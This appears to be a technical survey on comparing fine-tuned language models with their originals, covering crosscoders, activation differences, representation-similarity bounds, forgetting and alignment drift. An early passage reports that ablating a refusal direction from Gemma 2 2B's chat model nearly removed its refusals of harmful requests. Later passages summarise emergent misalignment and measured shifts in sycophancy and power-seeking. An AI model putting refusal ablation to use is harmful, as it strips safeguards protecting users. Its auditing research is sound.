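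Their case study of refusal is stronger because it includes interventions. They chose the 64 old features whose activity in Gemma 2 2B's chat version rose most on harmful instructions, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. The combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the original direction. Still, removing it from the chat model's hidden states reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the original direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. Features chosen the same way using the base model's activity had much weaker effects, and only 5 of the 64 appeared in both sets.

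So old features are enough to control refusal to a large extent, although fine-tuning may still have added something. Removing a vector whose cosine with the original direction is 0.51 takes away only about a quarter of the component along that direction each time, yet it worked about as well as removing the original direction. Several directions may control refusal, and a projection onto one of them could miss a change in another.

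### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary from both models. Each feature j has one activation f_j for a given token, but a separate vector for each model:

$$\hat h^{\mathrm{ref}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{ref}} + b^{\mathrm{ref}}, \qquad \hat h^{\mathrm{ft}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} + b^{\mathrm{ft}}.$$

If the reference model doesn't use a feature, its vector for that feature should shrink to zero. A researcher can look for new features by comparing the lengths of the two models' vectors for each feature. Because each model has its own vectors, the models don't need a common coordinate system. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore applies the method to models with different architectures, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

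Minder and colleagues found that many of the apparently new features were artefacts of training. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at the middle layer. The original type of crosscoder keeps activations sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\mathrm{ref}}\| + \|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|\big)$$

to the reconstruction error. This can produce false new features in two ways.

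Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty on vector length causes training to set a concept's base vector to zero, even though the base model has the concept. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of length. Representing the concept fully in the base model would reduce the squared error by 0.01 but add a penalty of 0.03, so the total loss is lower with a base vector of zero.

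The other is latent decoupling. A single feature with a vector of length 1 in each model can represent a concept that both models share, but so can two features, one with a vector only for the base model and one with a vector only for the chat model. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases, so it doesn't favour the shared feature.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues use latent scaling. For each supposedly new feature, they find the multiple β of its chat vector that best fits the hidden states of each model, and take the ratio:

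$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} - h^{m}(x)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\mathrm{ref}}}{\beta_j^{\mathrm{ft}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Fitting the crosscoder's reconstruction errors instead of the hidden states detects shrinkage, because the missing concept remains in the base model's error. Fitting the reconstructions detects decoupling. By these tests, most of the 3,176 "chat-only" features from the L1 crosscoder weren't specific to the chat model.

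The fix was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features active and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize a vector's length, so there is less pressure to shrink it. It also discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, because both would count toward the average. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, most chat-only features passed the tests. They included features for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own emotions. About 40% of them were mainly active on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

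Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features explain differences in behaviour. They added features to the base model's hidden states, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's real output. They ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by how much longer each feature's chat vector was than its base vector. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the top half reduced the KL near the start of the answer by 50%, compared with 6% for the bottom half. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

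Adding all of the better crosscoder's features reduced the KL by 78% near the start of the answer, but by only 59% over the whole answer. Adding the part of the chat model's hidden states that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct reduced the whole-answer KL slightly more. A divergence score based only on dictionary features would leave that part out. Minder and colleagues also can't tell a new feature from an old one that now activates in different situations, so their results don't settle whether feature drift is the main effect of fine-tuning.

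Narrow fine-tuning is harder still for crosscoders. Kassem and colleagues say that rare changes contribute little to the total reconstruction error, so features common to both models take up most of the dictionary's limited space. Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss term for how well the dictionary predicts the difference between the two models. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for non-shared features and uses only those to predict the difference. In ten narrowly fine-tuned models, it found features that could strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour, while earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects. By default, Kassem and colleagues trained the dictionary partly on the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, but they report that leaving this data out made no qualitative difference.

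### Reading the average difference

The Delta-Crosscoder, trained on about 200 million tokens, only matched a method that needs no dictionary at all. That method comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It runs both models on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averages the difference between their middle-layer hidden states at each of the first five tokens. The researchers then decode these average differences in three ways:

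- The logit lens turns the difference directly into a list of tokens.
- Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the difference into a prompt made of repeated words. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word that matches the inserted vector.
- Steering adds the difference to the hidden states while the fine-tuned model answers an unrelated question.

The results were often easy to interpret. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary".

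The study covered 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To avoid relying on human interpretation, the researchers gave the decoded results to an agent based on GPT-5, which tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. A second model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. For models trained on false facts, for example, an answer had to identify the right topic to get a 2 and include specific facts to get a higher grade.

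| Information available to the agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Decoded differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No decoded differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The decoded differences clearly helped, since the agent did better when it had them and asked no questions than when it asked 50 questions without them. But it usually identified only the general subject of the training. For example, an auditor might learn that a model's training involved baking and still not know which of its baking advice is false.

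The researchers also tested whether the average difference affects the model's predictions. Let v be its direction, scaled to length 1. They moved the fine-tuned model's hidden state back to the reference model's value along v and left every other direction alone:

$$\tilde h = h^{\mathrm{ft}} - v\,\big[v\cdot(h^{\mathrm{ft}} - h^{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

The bracket is the projection s. Removing this projection made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that they had overfitted by adding the same vector regardless of the subject. The Gemma model became slightly worse on ordinary text, but no more than when unrelated directions were removed.

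The choice of unrelated directions matters for such a test because a random vector may lie almost entirely in directions that later layers ignore. Replacing the component along it would then do little in any model. The researchers instead used the difference between the reference model's hidden states at two random tokens, because the model is more likely to use directions that it produces itself. Replacing the components along these directions had close to zero effect in the Qwen and Llama models, but a larger effect in Gemma. The researchers attribute this to a large overall change in Gemma's representations, which makes restoring the old values along almost any direction disruptive.

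The readable trace depends on how uniform the training data is. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well when its training included ordinary text, but this effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore keep most of what narrow fine-tuning taught it even when the trace is too weak for the agent to use. Ordinary chat tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace.

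## Can models with similar outputs have different representations?

Yes, even models with identical outputs can have different representations. In one example, a layer's hidden states formed a rectangle in the plane, and tripling the second coordinate of each state lowered CKA to 0.62. If the tripled states had been the input to a model's output layer, dividing the second coordinate of every token's unembedding vector by three would have restored every logit exactly. How much representations can differ when outputs are similar depends on how a researcher measures output similarity.

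### When outputs are identical

The theory covers models whose logits are inner products. The logit of token y for input x is f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the vector that enters the output layer and g(y) is the unembedding vector of y. In a language model, f(x) is the final hidden state after normalisation.

Identifiability theory studies how far a model's outputs determine its internals. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from an established result of this kind. Suppose two such models, both with m-dimensional vectors, give the same probability to every token for every input. Under a condition called diversity, there is an invertible matrix A such that

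$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad g(y)-g(y_0) = A^{-\top}\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big),$$

where y₀ is any fixed token.

The proof starts from the log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits because softmax divides both by the same sum. If two models have equal outputs, f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] therefore has the same value in both for every token y. Choosing m tokens gives m equations, written together as LᵀF = L′ᵀF′, where the columns of L are the differences g(y) − g(y₀), F stands for f(x), and primes mark the second model. Inverting Lᵀ gives F = AF′, where A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ is the same for every input.

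Diversity makes these inversions possible. It requires m tokens whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent, and inputs varied enough that their vectors span all m dimensions. The vocabulary must therefore have more than m tokens. Nielsen and colleagues note that language models easily meet this requirement, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer representation dimensions.

The result is stronger when fine-tuning leaves the unembedding matrix unchanged. L and L′ are then the same and A is the identity, so identical outputs imply identical vectors at the output layer. But a fine-tuned model's outputs are never exactly the same as its reference's, so it matters whether similar outputs also imply similar vectors.

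### How KL can be tiny when representations differ

It doesn't hold approximately if KL divergence is the measure of similarity. Nielsen and colleagues prove that for any positive number, however small, there are two models whose KL is below it and whose embeddings (the vectors f) are not linearly related. They build such a pair in four steps:

1. Give every token an unembedding vector of the same length ρ, each in a different direction.
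2. Place the embedding of each input closer in angle to one token than to any other. That token becomes the most probable one.
3. Make a second model by swapping the unembeddings of some tokens. Rotate the embeddings that belong to those tokens, so that each keeps its length and its angle to its own top token.
4. Increase ρ in both models and leave the embeddings where they are.

A two-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose tokens A, B, C and D point east, north, west and south, and each token has one input, whose embedding has length 1 and points the same way as the token. The second model swaps the directions of C and D, and of their inputs. No linear map connects the two sets of embeddings, because a map that keeps east and north in place must also keep west in place, and the second model has moved C's input from west to south.

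For the input that belongs to C, the first model's logits for A, B, C and D are −ρ, 0, ρ and 0. In the second model they are 0, −ρ, ρ and 0. The models agree on C and D and disagree only about A and B, which are both improbable when ρ is large. The other three inputs give the same result with different tokens, so the average KL is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\rho\,(1-e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho}+2+e^{-\rho}}.$$

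The disagreement grows in proportion to ρ, but the probability of the tokens involved shrinks exponentially. The table also includes the mean CCA (the average correlation between the best-matching directions in the two sets of embeddings) and the distance between the two models' logits.

| ρ | Probability of the top token | KL (nats) | Logit distance | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
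| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 | 14.1 | 0.5 |

With a more thorough permutation, Nielsen and colleagues reduced mean CCA to 0.001 or less. As they raised ρ from 3 to 18, KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 and CCA hardly changed. They also prove that when each input has a single correct label, two models can fit their training data almost perfectly and still have dissimilar representations.

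The construction needs a model that is nearly certain about every input, and language models often aren't. When several next tokens are plausible, a low KL requires the two models to give each of them similar probabilities, which leaves less room for the construction. But most of a 50,000-token vocabulary still has negligible probability, and KL barely constrains how the two models rank those tokens.

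The evidence from trained models is more limited. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a ten-category image dataset, and restricted the embeddings to two dimensions. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, but between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean CCA of only 0.55. However, the KL between them was about 1.1 nats, so their performance was similar but their outputs were not. Restricting the embeddings to two dimensions also makes such rearrangements more likely than they would be in thousands of dimensions. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks tended to have closer outputs and more similar representations.

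### A bound from the logits

In the table above, the logit distance rises as KL falls. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that a small logit distance does guarantee similar representations. They first centre the logits u(x), so that they average zero across tokens, and define

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2.$$

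If both models have m-dimensional representations, then

$$\text{mean CCA} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}.$$

Here μ_m is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's logits. It measures how much the logits vary along the weakest of the m directions that the model can use, and it must be positive. In the four-token example, d² is 2ρ² and μ_m is ρ², so the guaranteed minimum is 0 for every ρ. The true value of 0.5 is above this minimum, so the bound still holds as the models become more confident.

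The bound is useful for a large model only if μ_m, the value for that weakest direction, is large enough. Suppose two models each have 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and their logits typically differ by 0.1 per token. The squared logit distance is then 500. Mean CCA must be at least 0.88 if μ_m is 1, but if μ_m is 0.1, the bound is negative and doesn't constrain mean CCA at all.

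KL controls the logit distance only under a further assumption. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, with τ below 1/3, then

$$2\,\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

(The left-hand inequality needs no such assumption.) With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 0.00002 and is usually far smaller. If τ is 10⁻¹⁰ and the KL is 0.001 nats, a very close match, the formula allows a logit distance of up to about 146,000. That is no constraint, because two vectors of 50,000 log-probabilities that all lie between −23 and 0 can't be more than about 5,150 apart. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the KL bound is too weak for practical use, and they show that the division by τ is nearly unavoidable.

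### How the two linear maps fit together

The CCA bound applies to both the embeddings and the unembeddings, but separately. If two models have identical outputs, the linear map between their embeddings must be the inverse transpose of the map between their unembeddings. The bound doesn't show how quickly the maps approach this relationship as the outputs get closer, and high CCA for both sets of vectors isn't enough to establish it. For example, doubling every embedding while leaving the unembeddings unchanged keeps both CCA values at 1 but doubles every logit, which can change the probabilities a great deal.

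Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another measure, d_rep, which takes the linear map from the unembeddings and tests it on the embeddings. They choose a reference token and m others, calculate A from them as in the proof above, and measure the distance between f(x) and Af′(x). They then take the root mean square over all inputs and all possible choices of tokens. The result is zero exactly when the outputs are identical, and

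$$d_{\mathrm{rep}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2m}{k-1}}\;\frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

where k is the number of tokens and σ_min is the smallest singular value of L over all choices. For 4,096 dimensions and 50,000 tokens, the square root is about 0.4, so the difficulty lies in σ_min. The theorem assumes that every choice of tokens gives an invertible L, which is stricter than diversity. Two tokens with almost the same unembedding vector satisfy this assumption but make σ_min tiny and the bound very loose. A real vocabulary could easily contain such a pair.

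### A test with distilled models

The bounds suggest that training a model to match another model's logits should preserve the other model's representation better than matching its probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. One of their datasets, SUB, contains synthetic bird images, each labelled with one of 33 classes and one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The teacher learned both labels. After distillation, they trained a linear classifier to recover the attribute from each student's embeddings.

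| Model | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy on attribute | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL classified birds as well as its teacher but lost almost all the linearly readable information about their attributes, for which guessing would score 3%. The gap in mean CCA between KL and the logit methods was smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Mean CCA there was 0.52 for KL and about 0.77 for both logit methods.

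This is good evidence that models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in their internal representations. It is weaker evidence that the same holds for models with equal KL from the teacher, because on SUB the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL. Some of the KL-trained student's dissimilarity may therefore come from matching the teacher's outputs less closely. None of these experiments used language models. Nielsen and colleagues add that matching logits also means copying how the teacher treats very unlikely labels, which could be mostly noise.

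### What carries over to a fine-tuned model

All these theorems apply only to the vectors that enter the output layer, and only for the probe inputs used. They don't cover intermediate layers, such as layer 10 of a 32-layer model, where Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability as an open problem. Two models can have identical final hidden states but different earlier ones. In one of the two-layer examples used to explain TuCo, both models reach the same final vector, but the intermediate vector is h in one and 2h in the other.

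A constructed pair proves that something is possible, not that training often produces it. Fine-tuning starts with A equal to the identity, and the construction requires whole groups of tokens to trade places. If the unembedding matrix stays fixed, such a swap is impossible. The difference in logits is then simply the unembedding matrix multiplied by the difference in embeddings, so a small logit distance directly limits how far the embeddings have moved. (The limit is again loosest in the direction to which the logits respond least.)

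KL can still be small after a moderate change in that case. In the four-token example with ρ at 10, suppose fine-tuning rotates one embedding by 20 degrees and leaves the unembeddings unchanged. The relative L2 distance is 0.35, several times what Huang and colleagues measured at the last layer of their fine-tuned models, and the logit distance is 4.9. But KL is only 0.0024 nats, because the top token still has a probability above 0.997. A KL penalty during training therefore does not guarantee that hidden states stay close to their original values, even at the last layer.

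### Small changes with a large effect on the output

Similar representations with different outputs are easier to produce. Suppose an output layer has two tokens with unembeddings (0, 20) and (0, −20), ignoring normalisation. A hidden state of (10, 0.1) gives logits of 2 and −2, so the first token has a probability of 98%. If fine-tuning moves the hidden state to (10, −0.1), that probability falls to 2%. The relative L2 distance is only 0.02 and the cosine distance 0.0002, but the KL is 3.9 nats. Moving the original hidden state to (20, 0.1) gives a relative L2 distance of 1 but leaves the logits unchanged, so the KL is zero.

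For a change δ that alters the logits only slightly, with the same unembeddings in both models,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}_{y\sim p}\big[g(y)\cdot\delta\big].$$

The variance is over tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so a move matters if it shifts the logits of probable tokens by different amounts. It matters less when the model is confident. Lowering the second coordinate by 0.01 adds about 14 times as much KL when the two tokens start out equally probable as when the first has 98%. This is also why the disagreements in the construction added so little KL when ρ was large.

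*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) reports a mismatch of this kind in trained models. In GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers compared the same word in two sentences, such as a mouse that a cat chases and a wireless mouse that needs batteries. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states and used the logit lens to calculate the KL divergence between the next-token predictions.

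In GPT-2, the average cosine distance between hidden states for words with unrelated meanings rose from 0.07 in early layers to 0.22 in the middle, then fell to 0.17 in late layers. The average KL divergence between the predictions rose throughout, from 2.1 to 10.7 to 16.5. So the hidden states moved partly back together in the late layers, where the predictions differed most. The larger models had the same general pattern, although in Qwen the cosine distance rose again at the last layer.

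Scott and colleagues tested whether the late hidden states still carried the distinction by moving the word's hidden state from one sentence into the other. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the sentence the hidden state came from. A high match is close to guaranteed when so few layers remain, but the result does confirm that two vectors separated by a modest angle can produce very different predictions.

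The study compares two inputs within one model and involves no fine-tuning. The corresponding result for a fine-tuned model and its reference would be a low cosine distance in the late layers and a high output KL. That seems plausible, since the same output layer would turn small differences into large ones, but someone would have to measure it.

The details are also open to doubt. An average KL of 16.5, if it is in nats, means that tokens drawn from one prediction are typically about 14 million times less probable under the other, which is a surprisingly large difference for the word after "mouse". Scott and colleagues describe multiplying hidden states by the unembedding matrix but don't mention the final normalisation step. If they left it out, longer hidden states in late layers would raise KL without any change in angle, much as a larger ρ raises the logit distance.

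Some of the sentence pairs can't test meaning. One pair that passed the checks for all three models contrasts a pen "for writing" with a pen "for pigs", but the words before "pen" are the same in both sentences. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state for "pen" should be identical in the two sentences. In other pairs, the words before the ambiguous word differ but don't settle its meaning. These flaws weaken the conclusions about how models represent ambiguity. They matter less for the contrast between angle and prediction, which requires only that the two hidden states differ, whatever the reason.

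## Which measures predict changes in behaviour?

In theory, a model's hidden states can change a lot while its outputs barely change, and vice versa. Only experiments can show which kind of measure tracks changes in trained models' behaviour. The most systematic experiments study forgetting.

### Forgetting in a toy network

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Testing many possible explanations takes too many training runs to be practical with a language model, so they did most of the testing on a three-layer image network.

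They first trained the network jointly to classify pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, for example, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers. They then fine-tuned the network on the digit task alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

Because the digit task has several correct answers, two fine-tuned networks can be equally accurate but at very different distances from the original. The first stage of training taught the network to give each of the five correct digits a probability of about 0.2. Suppose fine-tuning then teaches it to answer 0 for every even digit, with a probability of 0.96 for 0 and 0.01 for each of the other four correct digits. KL(ref‖ft) is then 2.08 nats. A network that keeps the original probabilities is just as accurate, with a KL of about zero.

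Shenfeld and colleagues compared five training methods, with roughly 500 runs of each, counting intermediate checkpoints. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(ref‖ft) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(ft‖ref) on the new task | 0.93 |
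| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Weight change, spectral norm or weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. KL predicted forgetting much better than any measure of the weights or activations, even though it was computed only on digit images and the forgotten task involved clothing. The activation measures predicted it poorly because the same amount of movement led to different amounts of forgetting under different training methods.

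The L2 distance between output probabilities predicted changes in behaviour no better than measures of weight change did, so measuring outputs isn't enough by itself. KL may do better because it keeps rising as a probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, while the L2 distance barely changes. Using KL instead of another measure mattered far more than the direction of KL.

KL probably looks better in this network than it would elsewhere because both tasks use the same ten output labels. A network that learns to answer 0 for every even digit may also become more likely to give label 0 to a piece of clothing, and KL on the digit task measures this kind of shift. Language models also share a vocabulary across tasks, but a preference for one answer format in chemistry won't necessarily carry over to programming so directly.

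Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether lowering KL reduces forgetting. They calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy on the digit task with the smallest possible KL from the original network, then trained networks on those labels with supervised learning. These networks forgot less than those trained with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because only the labels changed.

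The number of changed weights is a poor measure because it depends on the number format used in training. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning updates only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a number format so coarse that it rounds away small updates. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the updates were no longer confined to a small share of the weights, but the models performed identically.

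### The weaker result in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. The quadratic fit of forgetting against KL had an R² of 0.71. They attribute the drop from 0.96 to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, a plausible but untested explanation.

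The table of competing measures covers only the toy network, so it can't show that KL predicts better than hidden-state measures in a language model. Another result suggests that the gap may be smaller in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues took models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task and compared their representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the original model. They used CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, which also caused more forgetting.

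*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the link with KL was weaker. Across its runs, KL(ref‖ft) and forgetting had a Pearson correlation of 0.52, which can't be compared directly with the R² of 0.52 for activations in the table. Squaring the correlation gives 0.27, the share of variation that a straight line would account for, compared with 0.71 for Shenfeld and colleagues' curve. Even these two values aren't fully comparable, because a curve can always fit at least as well as a straight line.

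The individual results are more informative than the correlation. Chen and colleagues list KL and forgetting for 18 runs, which cover two small models, three new tasks and three training methods. The methods were reinforcement learning, supervised training on correct answers written by a larger model, and supervised training on correct answers written by the original model. For every combination of model and task, reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But in four of the six comparisons between the two supervised methods, the run with the higher KL showed less forgetting.

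KL was also a poor guide across tasks. After reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL of 70.6 from the original model and did slightly better than the original on other tasks. After supervised training on general-knowledge questions, its KL was 39.3, but its score on other tasks fell by 34.6 percentage points. Supervised training on the puzzle gave KL values from 797 to 1,255. Values this large are probably totals over whole answers. If so, dividing by answer length might strengthen the correlation, but it wouldn't remove the reversals within a task unless the two supervised models wrote answers of very different lengths.

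KL therefore seems to distinguish a cautious training method from a disruptive one, which is a fairly easy test. It is less clear whether KL can be used to identify which of two supervised runs has done more damage, which is closer to what a developer choosing between checkpoints needs. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from 100 examples, so noise may account for some of the reversals.

### Measuring KL on the old tasks

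A KL measured on chemistry questions contains no direct information about programming. Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence relevant to forgetting is the one on the old task, and that the new task can stand in for it only if the two kinds of input are similar enough. Their argument rests on a bound. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, let H be the maximum length of an answer, and let K be the average next-token KL(ref‖ft) on old prompts, with the preceding text sampled from the reference model. Then

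$$|\text{change in average reward on the old task}| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,K}.$$

The proof has three steps. The average reward can change by at most B times the total variation between the two models' answers. By Pinsker's inequality, that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL between whole answers. By the chain rule, that KL is at most HK.

A good reason to measure KL on old prompts rather than new ones is that only a KL of zero on the old prompts guarantees that the model has lost no performance on them. But the bound that KL places on the loss of average reward is too loose to serve as a test. With answers of up to 200 tokens and a reward of 0 or 1, ruling out a loss of more than 10 percentage points requires an average KL of at most 0.0001 nats per token. At 0.01 nats per token, average reward could fall from 1 to 0 without violating the bound. A large KL on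 the old task can also be harmless, for example if the model words its correct answers differently.

Shenfeld and colleagues correctly object that a general-purpose language model has no definite list of old tasks, so nobody can measure KL on all of them. A researcher can still measure KL on a sample of the skills that matter most. In Luo and colleagues' setting, the old data may be unavailable for reasons of privacy or cost, so they restrict further movement of the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, as a rough substitute for restricting the old-task KL.

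### Changes in alignment

Benchmark accuracy measures only one kind of behaviour. A model can keep all its skills but become less honest, or start to help with requests it used to refuse. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour far outside that task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. Some of those models then suggested self-harm in answer to everyday questions, or expressed racist views.

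Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, looked for less extreme changes after ordinary training. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on maths and programming, and tested them on 15 aspects of alignment, such as refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.5. Of the 60 average changes after supervised fine-tuning, 28 were for the better and 30 for the worse, so knowing the size of a change barely helps to predict whether it was harmful.

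For seven of the aspects, they also measured a change inside the model. They collected pairs of examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, and averaged the hidden states for each side at the layer where the two sides were easiest to separate. They then calculated how much fine-tuning had changed the distance between the averages:

$$\text{separation ratio} = \frac{\|\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}\|_{\mathrm{ft}}}{\|\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}\|_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

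If the averages were 3 units apart before training and 2.4 afterwards, the ratio is 0.8. The ratio doesn't change if fine-tuning only rotates the hidden states or adds the same vector to both sides, so it is much more selective than a distance over the whole hidden state.

| Concept | Correlation with change in behaviour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
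| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 |
| Corrigibility | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 |

All seven correlations remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. This is the best evidence so far that a change inside a model can track a change in alignment, although it has weaknesses.

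Five of the correlations are positive and two are negative. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the extracted direction may sometimes represent the absence of a behaviour, or that the score runs the opposite way. Either explanation could be right, but they proposed both after seeing the results. An auditor who finds that the separation for power-seeking has shrunk by 20% would need to know in advance whether that is an improvement.

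The points in these correlations are trained checkpoints, and those from the same run resemble each other, so the intervals may be too narrow. Supervised fine-tuning tended to change both the hidden states and the behaviour, while reinforcement learning changed neither very much. That difference could produce a high correlation even if the separation ratio couldn't rank supervised runs against each other. KL ranked such runs poorly in Chen and colleagues' data.

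### When the hidden states keep moving

In some of the same training runs, several behavioural scores, including sycophancy, got worse early in supervised fine-tuning and then partly recovered, while the distance between the model's hidden states and those of the original model rose throughout. A researcher who looked only at this distance would have concluded that the problem was still growing. Elcock and colleagues conclude that the recovery wasn't simply a return to the original representation, so the model may have reached similar behaviour with different internal representations.

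*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap of this kind. Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points. It connects every pair whose distance is at most some threshold, then raises the threshold and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. For a rectangle with corners at (2, 1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) and (2, −1), the short sides connect at a threshold of 2, leaving two clusters. The long sides connect at 4, which merges the clusters and creates a loop. The diagonals connect at 4.47, and the loop fills in. If fine-tuning triples the second coordinate of each point, the loop lasts from 6 to 7.21 instead. Rotating or shifting the rectangle changes none of these numbers.

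Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four models on conversations chosen to be helpful, harmless or a mixture of the two. At each checkpoint, they took the hidden state of the last token in each of 750 prompts and measured how much the pattern of clusters and loops in those states had changed since the previous checkpoint. In all four models, most of the change came early in training, where it peaked briefly and then declined rapidly.

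The hidden states of the three base models (TinyLlama, Gemma 3 1B and Mistral 7B) reorganised, but the models refused about 2–3% of harmful requests throughout. In Phi-3-mini, which had already been instruction-tuned, the refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data.

Malhotra and colleagues also compared next-token probabilities between checkpoints, and these showed that the models' behaviour did change. The refusal rate was too coarse to show this, because a model whose chance of refusing rises from 0.1% to 1% still almost never refuses. The topological movement peaked at the same time as the movement in the outputs or slightly earlier, so it may be an early sign of change. However, the study didn't test whether a larger topological change leads to a larger or more harmful change in behaviour.

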